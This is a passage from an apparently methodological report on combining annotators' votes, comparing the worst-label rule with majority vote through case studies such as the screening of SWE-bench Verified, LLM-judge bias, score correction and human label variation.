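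Later tests on proofs were less favourable. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, studied cases where valid proofs are rare and rejecting one could mean losing a discovery. They looked for rules that rejected as many invalid proofs as possible while rejecting no more than 0%, 5% or 10% of the valid ones. Two models each judged every proof 16 times.

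Rejecting a proof after one objection in 16 exceeded even the 10% limit with both models on two of the three benchmarks, one made up of university competition problems and the other of research problems. On the third, Hard2Verify, the same rule with GPT-5-mini rejected 82.9% of the invalid proofs and none of the valid ones, which matched the best possible threshold. The model and the number of votes were the same in all three cases, so a builder cannot assume that a threshold that works on one set of items will work on another.

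Part of the difficulty is the number of votes, because, as *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) points out, an extra check can add an objection but never remove one. Requiring all 16 judgements to agree before rejecting a proof was too lenient. On the competition problems with a 5% limit, GPT-5-mini rejected 34.6% of the invalid proofs under that rule and 58.1% with the best intermediate threshold. Nie and colleagues chose that threshold on the same proofs they used for the test, so the 58.1% is somewhat inflated.

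Checking the objections worked better than any voting threshold. A model searches the proof for possible errors, then judges separately, in 16 further votes, whether each one is real and serious. One confirmed error is enough to reject the proof. On the competition problems, with a limit of 5% on rejected valid proofs, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 70.4% of the invalid proofs this way, compared with 38.4% for the best vote threshold. On the research problems, the figures were 58.0% and 35.9%.

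This still lets one person or model that notices a flaw overrule everyone else, which is the main advantage of the worst-label rule, but it removes many of the false alarms. In MacGyver, testing the shorter solution that an objector offers would serve the same purpose.

### A fact-checking panel

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested an any-vote rule on a panel of three language models, the same size as MacGyver's panel. The models read the evidence on 285 claims and decided whether it supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. A judge that overlooks the evidence on one side will not choose "conflicting", so that label takes more knowledge to give.

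Majority vote identified 77.3% of the 150 conflicting claims. Requiring only one vote for "conflicting" raised this to 89.3% but lowered accuracy on the 100 claims with one-sided evidence from 78% to 67%. In this sample, the any-vote rule labelled 18 more conflicting claims correctly and 11 more one-sided claims wrongly, a net gain of 7 correct labels.

The sample contained far more conflicting claims than usual because Xu was studying how judges handle them. In the development portion of the original dataset, 38 claims were conflicting and 427 were one-sided. If the panel performed equally well there, the any-vote rule would gain about 5 correct labels and lose about 47.

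The panel wrongly chose a side on 27 conflicting claims for which all three votes were available. The any-vote rule could have corrected 13 of these errors, where two judges had outvoted a third that had declined to choose a side. In the other 14, all three judges had chosen the same side, so no voting rule could have helped.

Some judges had enough information to object but did not. Xu asked newer models, in a separate conversation, whether the evidence pointed both ways. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the conflicting claims where they had earlier chosen a side. Asking a more specific question may therefore recover some objections that a general verdict leaves out.

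### When the judges are too strict

The case for using the worst label depends on annotators or judges approving too readily, but some panels reject too readily. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven language models judge 3,241 computer programs without running them. The reference was whether each program passed a full set of tests, and 80.4% did.

GLM-5-Turbo rejected 10.5% of the programs, whereas Doubao-Seed-1.6, the strictest judge, rejected 52.6%. The worst-label rule rejects a program if any judge does, so it would have rejected at least 52.6% too. Only 19.6% of the programs were wrong, so the rule would have wrongly rejected at least 33% of all the programs. Its accuracy could therefore have been at most 67%, compared with 82.4% for majority vote.

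One false alarm involved a problem about counting the n-digit whole numbers that start or end with 1. A program used a correct formula, 18 × 10ⁿ⁻² for n above 1, and passed every test. Four of the seven judges rejected it, one of them after working out a wrong formula. That judge resembles the MacGyver worker who marks down a good solution because of a shorter one that does not work.

False alarms were more common in close votes. When the panel split four to three, it rejected 33.7% of the correct programs, compared with 7.5% in all other votes. Shu attributes this partly to the panel having several strict judges that were poor at telling correct programs from incorrect ones.

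Shu's figures imply that about 79% of the programs with a four-to-three split were correct, whichever side had won. Accepting all of them would therefore have been more accurate than following the majority, which was right in only 62% of these cases. The panel as a whole would then have been right about 85% of the time. For these judges, it was better to require five objections out of seven to reject a program than to require four. One judge alone, GLM-5-Turbo, was right 87.2% of the time.

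## How well did the worst-label rule clean up SWE-bench?

SWE-bench is a benchmark of 2,294 real software problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a bug report or request, called an issue, and has to change the code to resolve it. Tests that the model never sees then grade the change. In 2024 OpenAI used the worst-label rule to remove unfair tasks from the benchmark. The rule removed many of them, but in a later audit OpenAI found flaws in at least 16% of the remaining tasks. The rule also discarded nearly nine in ten of the longest tasks.

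### How the screening worked

The hidden tests come from the code change that originally fixed the issue, so they sometimes check for details found only in that change. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the scikit-learn library. The issue is that a function ignores one of its settings. The tests require a warning whose exact wording the developers chose in a discussion the model cannot see, so a model could fix the problem sensibly and still fail.

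OpenAI had 93 developers with Python experience screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers separately rated each task on two scales, which OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* define roughly as follows.

| Severity | Issue description | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear | Every correct solution passes |
| 1 | Some gaps, but one sensible interpretation | Most correct solutions pass, but some unusual ones may fail |
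| 2 | Vague and open to several interpretations | Some perfectly reasonable solutions may fail |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand | Too narrow, too broad, or about something else |

OpenAI took the highest of the three severity ratings and dropped any task that scored 2 or 3 on either scale, so one annotator's rating was enough to remove a task. It also dropped tasks for which an annotator reported some other major problem. OpenAI's reasons were that annotators easily miss problems and that the problems can be ambiguous.

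At least one annotator found a serious problem with the description in 38.3% of tasks and with the tests in 61.1%. Altogether, the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 539. OpenAI released 500 of these as SWE-bench Verified. It acknowledged that the filter was probably "overzealous" and would remove some good tasks.

The annotators probably missed some unfair tests, for a reason similar to the one in MacGyver. To see that a test is unfair, they had to imagine a correct solution that would fail it, but they saw only the original solution. They could also raise false alarms, because they were not necessarily experts in the projects they judged, although they had time to study the code. Someone who doesn't know a project's conventions may find an issue vague when a regular contributor would know what to do.

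### Why filtering suits the rule, and what it cost

A false alarm does little harm when filtering tasks, as when vetting MacGyver's gold answers. It only removes a good task, while a miss leaves an unfair task in the benchmark, where every model that solves it correctly can be marked wrong. A benchmark builder can therefore accept many false alarms, as long as enough tasks remain.

The rule left OpenAI with only about 39 more tasks than it needed. At the same survival rate, the whole of SWE-bench would have yielded about 727 tasks, so a builder who wanted 1,000 would have needed a more lenient rule or new tasks. Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues estimate in *SPICE* that the labelling took about 2,265 hours, or four and a half hours for each released task.

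The rule also made the benchmark easier. Annotators expected about 22% of the original tasks, or roughly 377, to take an experienced developer more than an hour. Only 45 of these are in SWE-bench Verified, even though OpenAI kept as many of them as it could. About 12% of the longer tasks remained, compared with about 37% of the shorter ones.

The rule may have been right to remove many of the longer tasks, since tests for a large code change can require more specific details. OpenAI points out that models scored higher on Verified than on the original benchmark even among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks. But the effect was clearest for tasks of under an hour, so it is weak evidence about whether the rule was right to discard so many longer ones.

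Besides removing longer tasks, the screening favoured clearly written issues with well-defined solutions, as Brand and Denain (2025) note in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI. Developers often have to work from vaguer requests, and some of the discarded tasks might have been solvable with more context.

### How many tasks would majority vote have removed?

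OpenAI released the individual annotations, and two later papers report enough about them for an estimate. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) reduces each annotation to a yes or no, where yes means a severity of 2 or 3. Its figures imply that all three annotators agreed on 1,110 descriptions and 981 sets of tests. Oliva and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 for the tests and 0.24 for the descriptions (0.21 elsewhere in their paper). All of these alphas are far below the usual minimum of 0.667.

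If Oliva and colleagues calculated alpha from yes-or-no labels, as they did for their own annotations, the votes must have fallen roughly as follows.

| Annotators who reported a serious problem | Descriptions | Sets of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 1,048 | 660 |
| 1 of 3 | 400–465 | 340–440 |
| 2 of 3 | 125–185 | 280–380 |
| 3 of 3 | 62 | 321 |

Majority vote would have rejected 11–15% of the descriptions instead of 38.3%, and 35–41% of the sets of tests instead of 61.1%. Leaving aside the tasks with other major problems, it would have removed between 600 and 950 tasks, compared with about 1,160 under the worst-label rule. The range is wide because the number of tasks where both the description and the tests would have been rejected is unknown.

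The choice of rule mattered most for the descriptions. In more than 60% of the cases where someone found a description too vague, neither of the other two annotators agreed. When someone found the tests unfair, at least one other annotator usually agreed.

Unanimous objections to the tests seem to have been sound. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) gave two language models the issue and the tests for 67 tasks where all three annotators had faulted the tests but not the description. Both models rated the tests unfair in 65. OpenAI did not report a similar check of lone objections, which count under the worst-label rule but not under majority vote.

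Oliva and colleagues applied the same scales to 840 tasks from another dataset and learned more about why annotators disagree. Two of their seven annotators, all software engineering researchers, labelled each task, and weekly alpha never exceeded 0.67. The annotators agreed most about the tests in a week with many tasks from a project they had already discussed in depth, and least when they reached a project whose subject they knew little about. Missing knowledge was therefore probably one cause of disagreement. But they also kept disagreeing about what makes a test adequate, and knowing the code better would not necessarily settle that.

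### What the rule missed

The first estimates of the errors remaining in SWE-bench Verified were reassuring. Brand and Denain put the share of flawed tasks at 5–10%. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five systems on the leaderboard had solved, inspected 40 of them, and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks gave an estimate of about 6% of the benchmark. Also including tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved raised it to 10%.

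OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a larger audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
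|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions |
| Tests check behaviour that the issue doesn't ask for | 18.8% | The original change fixed three issues, but the task describes only one |
| Other | 5.1% | – |

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are a common reason for failure. But even if all the other tasks are sound, the 82 flawed ones are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, well above Brand and Denain's upper figure.

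Some of the other 362 tasks are probably flawed too, since a model can pass an unfair test if the original fix was in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes.

Aggarwal and Hu had their two model judges examine all 500 tasks and found unfair tests in 117, or 23%. They counted a task only if both judges objected, the opposite of OpenAI's rule. On tasks with known labels, one of the judges wrongly objected to 18% of the fair ones. Requiring both judges to object reduced this to 4% and still caught 89% of the unfair ones. Correcting for these error rates barely changes the 23%, although the tasks with known labels were clearer than many in the benchmark.

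Aggarwal and Hu also loosened the tests that the judges had faulted and reran 2,186 code changes that had failed only those tests, and 61% now passed. Some of these changes may still have been wrong, because weaker tests let more through. When they loosened tests that neither judge had faulted, using the same kind of loosening, 29% of the failed changes passed.

The screening appears to have roughly halved the share of tasks with unfair tests, from about 38% by majority vote to the 16–23% found in later checks. The comparison is only approximate because the standards differed. Aggarwal and Hu count a task as unfair if any reasonable correct solution would fail, and they rated 78 of their 117 cases as mild. OpenAI's annotators could give some of those tasks a severity of 1, which was too low to remove them.

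### Why did three pessimistic votes fail?

The main reason seems to be that the annotators overlooked the same problems. If they had erred independently and at the same rates on every task, the votes in the earlier table would imply that at most about 3% of the sets of tests nobody faulted were unfair. The actual share was much higher.

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reviewed these unanimously approved tests and removed 148 of about 660, or 22%. The recurring problem was tests that demanded an exact error message the issue did not give. No rule for counting votes could have caught these errors, because the annotators had all approved the tests. The 148 include tasks on which the paper's two reviewers could not agree, so slightly fewer may be clear errors.

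The calculation that assumes independent mistakes also implies that annotators who were alone in objecting to the tests were right only 10–40% of the time. That figure is unreliable for the same reason. If many unfair tests contain details that most annotators overlook, the lone objectors were right more often.

Problems that all three annotators missed were rarer in the issue descriptions. The same team removed 34 of about 1,050 descriptions that all three had accepted, typically because important information was available only through an external link. OpenAI had told the annotators not to follow such links, since a model would be given only the text of the issue.

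The worst-label rule also cannot find problems that annotators are not asked about. Annotators rated the tests on whether they would reject correct solutions, but could report that tests were too easy to pass only in a general question about other major problems. Aggarwal and Hu cite a project whose stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified rejected about 20% of the solutions from leading systems that the original tests had accepted.

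The remaining flaws are most common among the longer tasks. Aggarwal and Hu's judges found unfair tests in 58% of tasks that take more than an hour, compared with 13% of those that take under 15 minutes. The rule had already discarded about 88% of these longer tasks, and by this estimate only 19 of the remaining 45 have fair tests. A builder would learn little about performance on long tasks from so few.

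### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

After the first audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a separate benchmark of longer tasks, 731 of which are public. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 because about 30% of the public tasks were broken, according to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents examined each task several times, running the tests and searching the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five experienced engineers reviewed each task and escalated disagreements for further review. They found 249 broken tasks, 34.1% of the benchmark. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not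 flagged, so both figures could be too low.

The engineers' figure was higher, but not necessarily more accurate. They reported tests that were too easy to pass in 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1% for the agents, and they may have noticed more of them. But the agents could search a project's code for conventions that made a vague request clear, which would have prevented some false alarms. OpenAI had no trusted reference to check either figure against, and its own figure of 30% lies between the two.

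Models can pass some broken tasks. The best model had passed 80.3% of the public tasks by the time of the audit. If 249 of those tasks were broken, it must have passed at least 105 of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete solutions, so removing broken tasks can correct scores that are too high or too low.

SWE-Bench Pro offers a rough comparison with SWE-bench Verified because it did not go through OpenAI's 2024 screening, which used the worst-label rule. Aggarwal and Hu's judges found unfair tests in 35% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks and 23% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks. The screening may explain part of that gap, but SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are also longer, and nobody has measured how often the judges wrongly object to them.

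A builder can also repair a faulty task instead of discarding it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a revision that removed 89 of the 731 tasks and changed 391 of the 642 it kept. Repair takes more work than filtering, but a good task flagged by mistake is then edited unnecessarily instead of lost.

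## How does the rule change model scores and rankings?

With annotators like those in the running example, majority vote makes weak models look much better than they are. The worst-label rule scores weak models more accurately and with a wider gap between them, but it underrates strong models. Neither rule should change the order of two models if annotators make mistakes at the same rates on both. The order can flip if annotators miss flaws or wrongly fault good answers more often for one model than for the other.

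### From the true score to the observed score

Let S be a model's true score, the share of its answers that deserve the favourable label. Let M and F be the miss rate and false-alarm rate of the gold labels after the rule has combined the votes. The observed score is then S(1 − F) + (1 − S)M, which adds the good answers that keep their favourable label to the bad answers that the gold labels miss. Jain and colleagues applied the same formula to their judges.

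Observed score = S(1 − F) + (1 − S)M

In the running example, M is 0.5 and F about 0.007 under majority vote, against 0.125 and 0.143 under the worst-label rule.

| True score | Majority vote | Worst-label rule |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 34% |
| 40% | 70% | 42% |
| 90% | 94% | 78% |
| 100% | 99% | 86% |

The observed score is correct only when the two kinds of error cancel out, which happens at a true score of M / (M + F). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with a miss rate of 0.3 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, which overrates models with true scores below 75% and underrates those above. In the running example, the crossover for majority vote is at about 99%, so it overrates almost every model. The crossover for the worst-label rule is at about 47%, so it underrates good models.

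Subtracting one model's observed score from another's gives the observed gap.

Observed gap = true gap × (1 − M − F)

The true gap of 10 points between the 40% and 30% models shrinks to 4.9 points under majority vote and 7.3 under the worst-label rule. Smaller gaps require more data to distinguish from chance. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the 5% level, a builder would need about 1,420 answers from each model under majority vote, 690 under the worst-label rule and 350 with perfect labels. These figures assume that the two models' answers are separate random samples.

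### When does the ranking flip?

The gap formula applies when M and F are the same for both models. The better model then stays ahead on average, as long as M + F is below 1.

Now suppose the weaker model's flaws are harder to spot, so that each annotator misses 70% of them instead of 50%. The weaker model's observed score rises to 85% under majority vote and 50% under the worst-label rule. The stronger model still gets 70% and 42%, so the weaker one scores higher under both rules. A model that writes more fluently might gain this kind of advantage if its fluency makes annotators less inclined to look for flaws.

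The worst-label rule tolerates a somewhat larger difference in miss rates than majority vote does, but a smaller difference in false-alarm rates. The weaker model overtakes the stronger one when annotators miss about 55% of the weaker model's flaws under majority vote, and about 61% under the worst-label rule. If annotators raise more false alarms against the stronger model, it falls behind once each annotator wrongly faults 23% of its good answers under majority vote, but only 12% under the worst-label rule. This could happen to an inventive model whose workable solutions look absurd.

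Small leads are the least reliable. In MacGyver's comparison, people led GPT-4 by only 2.8 points, and a difference of three or four points in the gold labels' miss rates could produce a lead of that size.

### Two judges that preferred the weaker model

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real reversal. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A judge then read each model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key served as the trusted reference. These are the results for biology with Mistral Large as the judge.

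| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Score according to the judge | 69.9% | 82.6% |
| Judge's miss rate | 65.2% | 60.5% |
| Judge's false-alarm rate | 25.4% | 1.2% |

Gemma 3 was 4.8 points better than Qwen 2.5, but Mistral Large, as judge, scored it 12.7 points worse. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also ranked the two models in the wrong order. The main cause was the difference in false alarms between the models, which the worst-label rule would increase. Three independent judges with Mistral Large's error rates would put Qwen 2.5 about 9 points ahead under majority vote and about 37 points ahead under the worst-label rule.

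Some of these false alarms may have been fair criticism. The judge assessed the reasoning, while the answer key covers only the final letter, and a model can reason badly and still choose the right letter. But a builder who used the judge to estimate accuracy would have ranked the models wrongly.

Miss rates differed more in engineering. Mistral Large missed 36% of Gemma 3's wrong answers and 20% of Qwen 2.5's, and Gemma 3's true lead of 1.2 points appeared as 9.3 points. In law, the judge overrated both models by about 39 points, yet the observed gap of 2.5 points almost matched the true gap of 2.6. Fiedler attributes the close match to luck, because a judge that poor should have shrunk the gap to almost nothing.

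### Do search rankings survive a change of assessor?

Researchers have studied this question for decades in search evaluation, where gold labels record which documents are relevant to a search topic and assessors often disagree. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) examined whether those disagreements affect the ranking of systems submitted to TREC, a series of search evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST.

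Three of NIST's 14 assessors independently judged documents for each of 48 topics. Voorhees scored every system with different combinations of their judgements, using average precision, which is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of a system's results. The most lenient combination, the union, counts a document as relevant if any assessor did. The strictest, the intersection, counts it as relevant only if all three did, which makes it the worst-label rule with "not relevant" as the unfavourable label.

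The scores changed across the sets of judgements, but the rankings correlated very highly. Voorhees adds in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that the correlations were similarly high with other topics, measures and groups of assessors, and when she compared single opinions with group opinions. She concludes that a system's score means little by itself but comparisons between systems are stable.

Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the study on a newer collection with 43 topics and four grades of relevance. For each topic, two new annotators from a group of eight academics regraded documents. They often disagreed with the original assessors, with a Fleiss's kappa of only 0.17 to 0.28. Yet the new system rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 with the original one on Kendall's tau, which is based on how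 many pairs of systems stay in the same order. Without ties, a tau of 0.88 means that 94% of pairs did. Parry and colleagues report about the same correlation for the earlier study.

The gap formula helps explain this stability, although it does not apply exactly to average precision. An unusually strict assessor lowers every system's score, and if the effect is similar for all systems, their ranking stays the same.

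The exceptions were mostly systems that used large language models or had learned from their output. Some of these fell several places under the new grades. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of tuning on the same collection had fitted some systems to the original assessors' preferences. Such a system would also benefit from those assessors' mistakes, so its score would be too high relative to its rivals'.

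They also tested how closely the new grades reproduced the original ones. They ranked documents by the new grades and scored the result as if it came from a search system. Ranking by the lower of the two new grades scored 0.76, by the average 0.81 and by the higher 0.79. The margins of error were 0.05 to 0.07, so the test does not clearly favour any of the three.

### Correcting the score

A builder who knows M and F can recover the true score by rearranging the first formula.

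S = (observed score − M) / (1 − M − F)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the running example, the 40% model's observed score under the worst-label rule is 41.8%, and (0.418 − 0.125) / 0.732 gives back 0.40. The correction works equally well for majority vote if the builder knows the rates exactly.

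The builder has to estimate M and F by comparing gold labels with a trusted reference on a sample of items. Dividing by 1 − M − F magnifies any error in those estimates. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. Suppose the trusted sample has 100 efficient and 100 inefficient solutions, and the benchmark is large enough for its own sampling error to be negligible. The 95% margin of error for the 40% model is then about 12 points under majority vote and 6.5 under the worst-label rule. So even a builder who plans to correct the scores has a reason to prefer the rule with the smaller M + F.

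The correction becomes useless as M + F approaches 1. Suppose M is 0.7 and F is 0.2. A model with a true score of 40% then has an observed score of 74%. If the builder estimates M as 0.73, the corrected score is 14%, while an estimate of 0.67 gives 54%. When M + F equals 1, every model has the same expected observed score, so the correction cannot recover the true scores. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes that case for this reason.

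*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored AI agents carrying out transactions and caught only about 20% of the known kinds of defect. In one batch it reported no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction cannot produce a positive estimate from a count of zero. In batches where the judge reported defects, the correction suggested that there were three to six times as many as it reported. The paper treats this as only a rough indication because the judge's false-alarm rate had not been measured.

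Lee and colleagues show that a trusted sample can have a different mix of good and bad items from the benchmark, as long as the chance of an error depends only on the item's true label. This condition fails if annotators adjust to how common bad items are, or if they find one model's flaws harder to spot than another's.

If the miss rates differ between models, using the same M and F for both widens the gap between their scores but cannot correct a wrong ranking, because the correction divides both scores by the same number. For example, the weaker model, whose flaws annotators miss 70% of the time, has an observed score of 85% under majority vote. Correcting it with the stronger model's error rates gives 70%. The stronger model's corrected score is 40%, so the weaker model's false lead grows from 15 points to 30.

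Fiedler's biology questions show the same effect. The judge gave Qwen 2.5 a false 12.7-point lead over Gemma 3, and a correction based on Qwen 2.5's error rates alone widened it to 33 points. Estimating the rates separately for each model removed the false lead. However, M + F for Gemma 3 was about 0.91, and the 95% interval for the gap ran from 64 points in Qwen 2.5's favour to 53 points in Gemma 3's.

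A method called PPI++ worked better. It starts from the model's average score on the trusted sample, then adjusts it by the difference between the judge's average scores on the full benchmark and on that sample. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is worse. With trusted labels for both models, PPI++ put Gemma 3 ahead but overestimated its lead at about 14 points. The method needs new trusted labels for every model, which makes it expensive for a public benchmark that keeps adding models.

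### One vote on many items or several on fewer?

A builder with a fixed budget can also collect one vote per item on three times as many items, instead of aggregating three votes per item. Dorner and Hardt proved that single votes on more items are better than majority votes among an odd number of annotators for finding out which of two classifiers (programs that give each item one of two labels) is more accurate.

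For example, if three annotators label each item and each is right with probability q, majority vote widens the expected gap between the classifiers by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. Having three times as many items reduces the random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, so the extra items do more than the extra votes to tell the classifiers apart.

The proof applies to large budgets, but Dorner and Hardt also checked almost five billion combinations of error rates and smaller budgets and found no convincing exception. They assume annotators are more likely to be right than wrong on every item, and that additional unlabelled items cost almost nothing. They also assume annotators are at least as accurate on items that only the better classifier gets right as on items that only the worse one gets right.

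The running example is a harder case for single votes because annotators are right about inefficient solutions only half the time, which narrowly fails the first assumption. The proof also does not cover the worst-label rule. The next table shows the earlier calculation repeated with an 80% chance of detecting the difference between models with true scores of 40% and 30%.

| Method | Answers needed per model | Votes needed per model |
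|---|---|---|
| One vote per answer | 1,742 | 1,742 |
| Three votes, worst-label rule | 687 | 2,061 |
| Three votes, majority vote | 1,420 | 4,260 |

Single labelling still needs the fewest votes, but the worst-label rule needs only slightly more, while majority vote needs far more. The worst-label rule becomes cheaper overall once an extra answer costs more than about 30% as much as a vote, which is likely if someone has to write and check a new problem for each extra answer. If annotators miss 70% of the inefficient solutions and never raise false alarms, the worst-label rule needs about 3% fewer votes than single labelling, even when answers are free. So Dorner and Hardt's advice mostly still holds when errors are one-sided, but by a much smaller margin.

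If annotators' errors favour the weaker model enough to reverse the ranking, adding items only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. Suppose that annotators miss 60% of the weaker model's flaws and 50% of the stronger model's. Single votes and majority vote both rank the weaker model first. The worst-label rule keeps the correct order, but narrowly, at 42% to 41%.

Other research on rating budgets reaches mixed conclusions. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports single labelling. It found that rankings were consistently more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings on half as many documents. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that a fixed budget can give more reproducible results with as many as 100 responses per item. Dorner and Hardt aim to find which classifier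 more often matches a single correct label, whereas the second paper simulates the variation in people's responses and treats it as part of what an evaluation should measure.

With single labelling, a builder also can't measure disagreement. Dorner and Hardt recommend first collecting several labels on a small sample, to improve the instructions and choose suitable annotators. They make an exception for builders who need an accurate score, not just a ranking.

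### What to publish

A builder should release every vote with an anonymous code for the annotator who cast it, so that users can apply another rule and see who made most of the objections. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) notes that public benchmarks often leave these codes out.

The builder should also state the exact rule, including how it treats ties and missing votes, and report every model's score under both majority vote and the worst-label rule. With three annotators and two labels, the difference between a model's two scores is the share of its answers that exactly one annotator rejected. In the example where the weaker model's flaws are harder to spot, that share is 35% for the weaker model and 28% for the stronger one. An expert could check a sample of these answers from each model to see whether the objectors were right equally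 often for both. The expert should also check some unanimously approved answers, because the weaker model leads under both rules in this example, which shows that the rules can agree on a wrong ranking.

Fiedler recommends that a builder with a trusted sample report the miss and false-alarm rates separately for each model, with confidence intervals, and say whether the published scores are raw or corrected. If the rates differ clearly between models, the builder should make a weaker claim about which is better instead of choosing the correction that gives the most convenient result.

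Individual votes also allow a more thorough test of a ranking. NIST's *Judgment Sets (“Qrels”)* describes such a test for question-answering systems, with three judges for each of 198 questions. Choosing one judge per question gives 3¹⁹⁸ possible sets of gold labels. NIST drew about 100,000 of them at random, added sets based on adjudication, strict majority, union and intersection, and ranked the systems under each set. A benchmark builder could do the same and publish how often each pair of models switches order.

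## What if annotators disagree about values and not facts?

Misses and false alarms are errors relative to a true label, so the calculations for majority vote and the worst-label rule make sense only if a true label exists. Whether a shorter solution exists is a question of fact, but a remark such as "You're being ridiculous" may be neither truly offensive nor truly inoffensive. If so, neither rule can be more accurate than the other. Majority vote records what most of the panel thought, and the worst-label rule records whether anyone objected.

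Suppose 20% of potential annotators find the remark offensive. With three randomly chosen annotators, the gold label is "offensive" 10% of the time under majority vote and 49% of the time under the worst-label rule. With 11 annotators, the figures are 1% and 91%. As annotators are added, majority vote becomes more likely to erase the minority view, and the worst-label rule becomes more likely to label the remark offensive.

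### Human label variation

In *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators' labels. Careful annotators may differ because the item is ambiguous, they are unsure, their opinions differ, or several answers are correct. Slips of attention count as errors, not variation. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because the latter implies that the views cannot all hold. She thinks a single gold label suits a question such as "Does this image contain a bird?" but often doesn't suit one such as "Is this comment toxic?"

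Plank asks dataset builders to release each annotator's labels, at least for part of a dataset, and to describe the annotators and the labelling process. Researchers can then train and score models on the label distribution, the share of annotators who chose each label. If two of three annotators call a comment sexist, the distribution is two thirds "sexist" and one third "not sexist". In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) measure a model's error as twice the difference between the predicted and actual shares. A model that predicts two thirds "sexist" for this comment has an error of 0, while one that answers "sexist" with certainty has an error of 0.67.

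A distribution also lets users choose their own threshold. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) uses comments from the platform Civil Comments, where each comment's toxicity score is the share of its annotators (up to ten) who called it toxic. Labeling a comment toxic if its score is above 0 applies the worst-label rule, and raising the threshold to above 0.5 applies majority vote.

Small panels give a poor estimate of the distribution of labels. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues kept ratings from 104 people on each of 350 chatbot conversations for *DICES Dataset* (2023). That many ratings reduce the margin of error to about 8 percentage points, but few builders could afford them for a large benchmark. A distribution also mixes mistakes with considered opinions, and Plank describes separating them as an important open challenge.

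Training models on the distribution of annotators' votes has had mixed results. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's tests, it brought small language models closer to the annotators' votes on disputed comments but further from them on unanimous ones. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found that accuracy on disputed posts was about 58% whether they trained on distributions or majority labels. However, they appear to have measured accuracy against the majority label, so learning the minority's view would not have raised a model's score.

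### How minority opinions fared in sexism detection

In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) compared majority vote with a minority rule, which takes the label that the fewest annotators chose. They tested these on two English datasets. They used EDOS, which has 20,000 posts from Gab and Reddit with three annotators each, and about 5,700 posts from a Twitter dataset with five annotators each. For EDOS, they also included the experts' gold labels in the comparison.

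The minority rule differs from the worst-label rule because it makes the gold label "not sexist" when two annotators call a post sexist and one does not. It still labelled more posts sexist than majority vote did, at 34.3% against 31.5% on Twitter and 27.9% against 24.4% in EDOS. All five annotators agreed on 66% of the Twitter posts, which implies that the worst-label rule, which needs only one annotator to call a post sexist, would have labelled about 50% of all the Twitter posts sexist.

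EDOS also sorts sexist posts into 11 types. Pandya and colleagues singled out five that annotators easily overlook, including threats, dehumanisation and backhanded compliments. These five made up 26.1% of the labels under the minority rule, 10.9% under majority vote and 12.0% of the experts' labels. In one post, the writer sees a woman drive into a garage door and jokes that women are good at stunt work. The majority labelled this a descriptive attack, and the minority labelled it a backhanded compliment.

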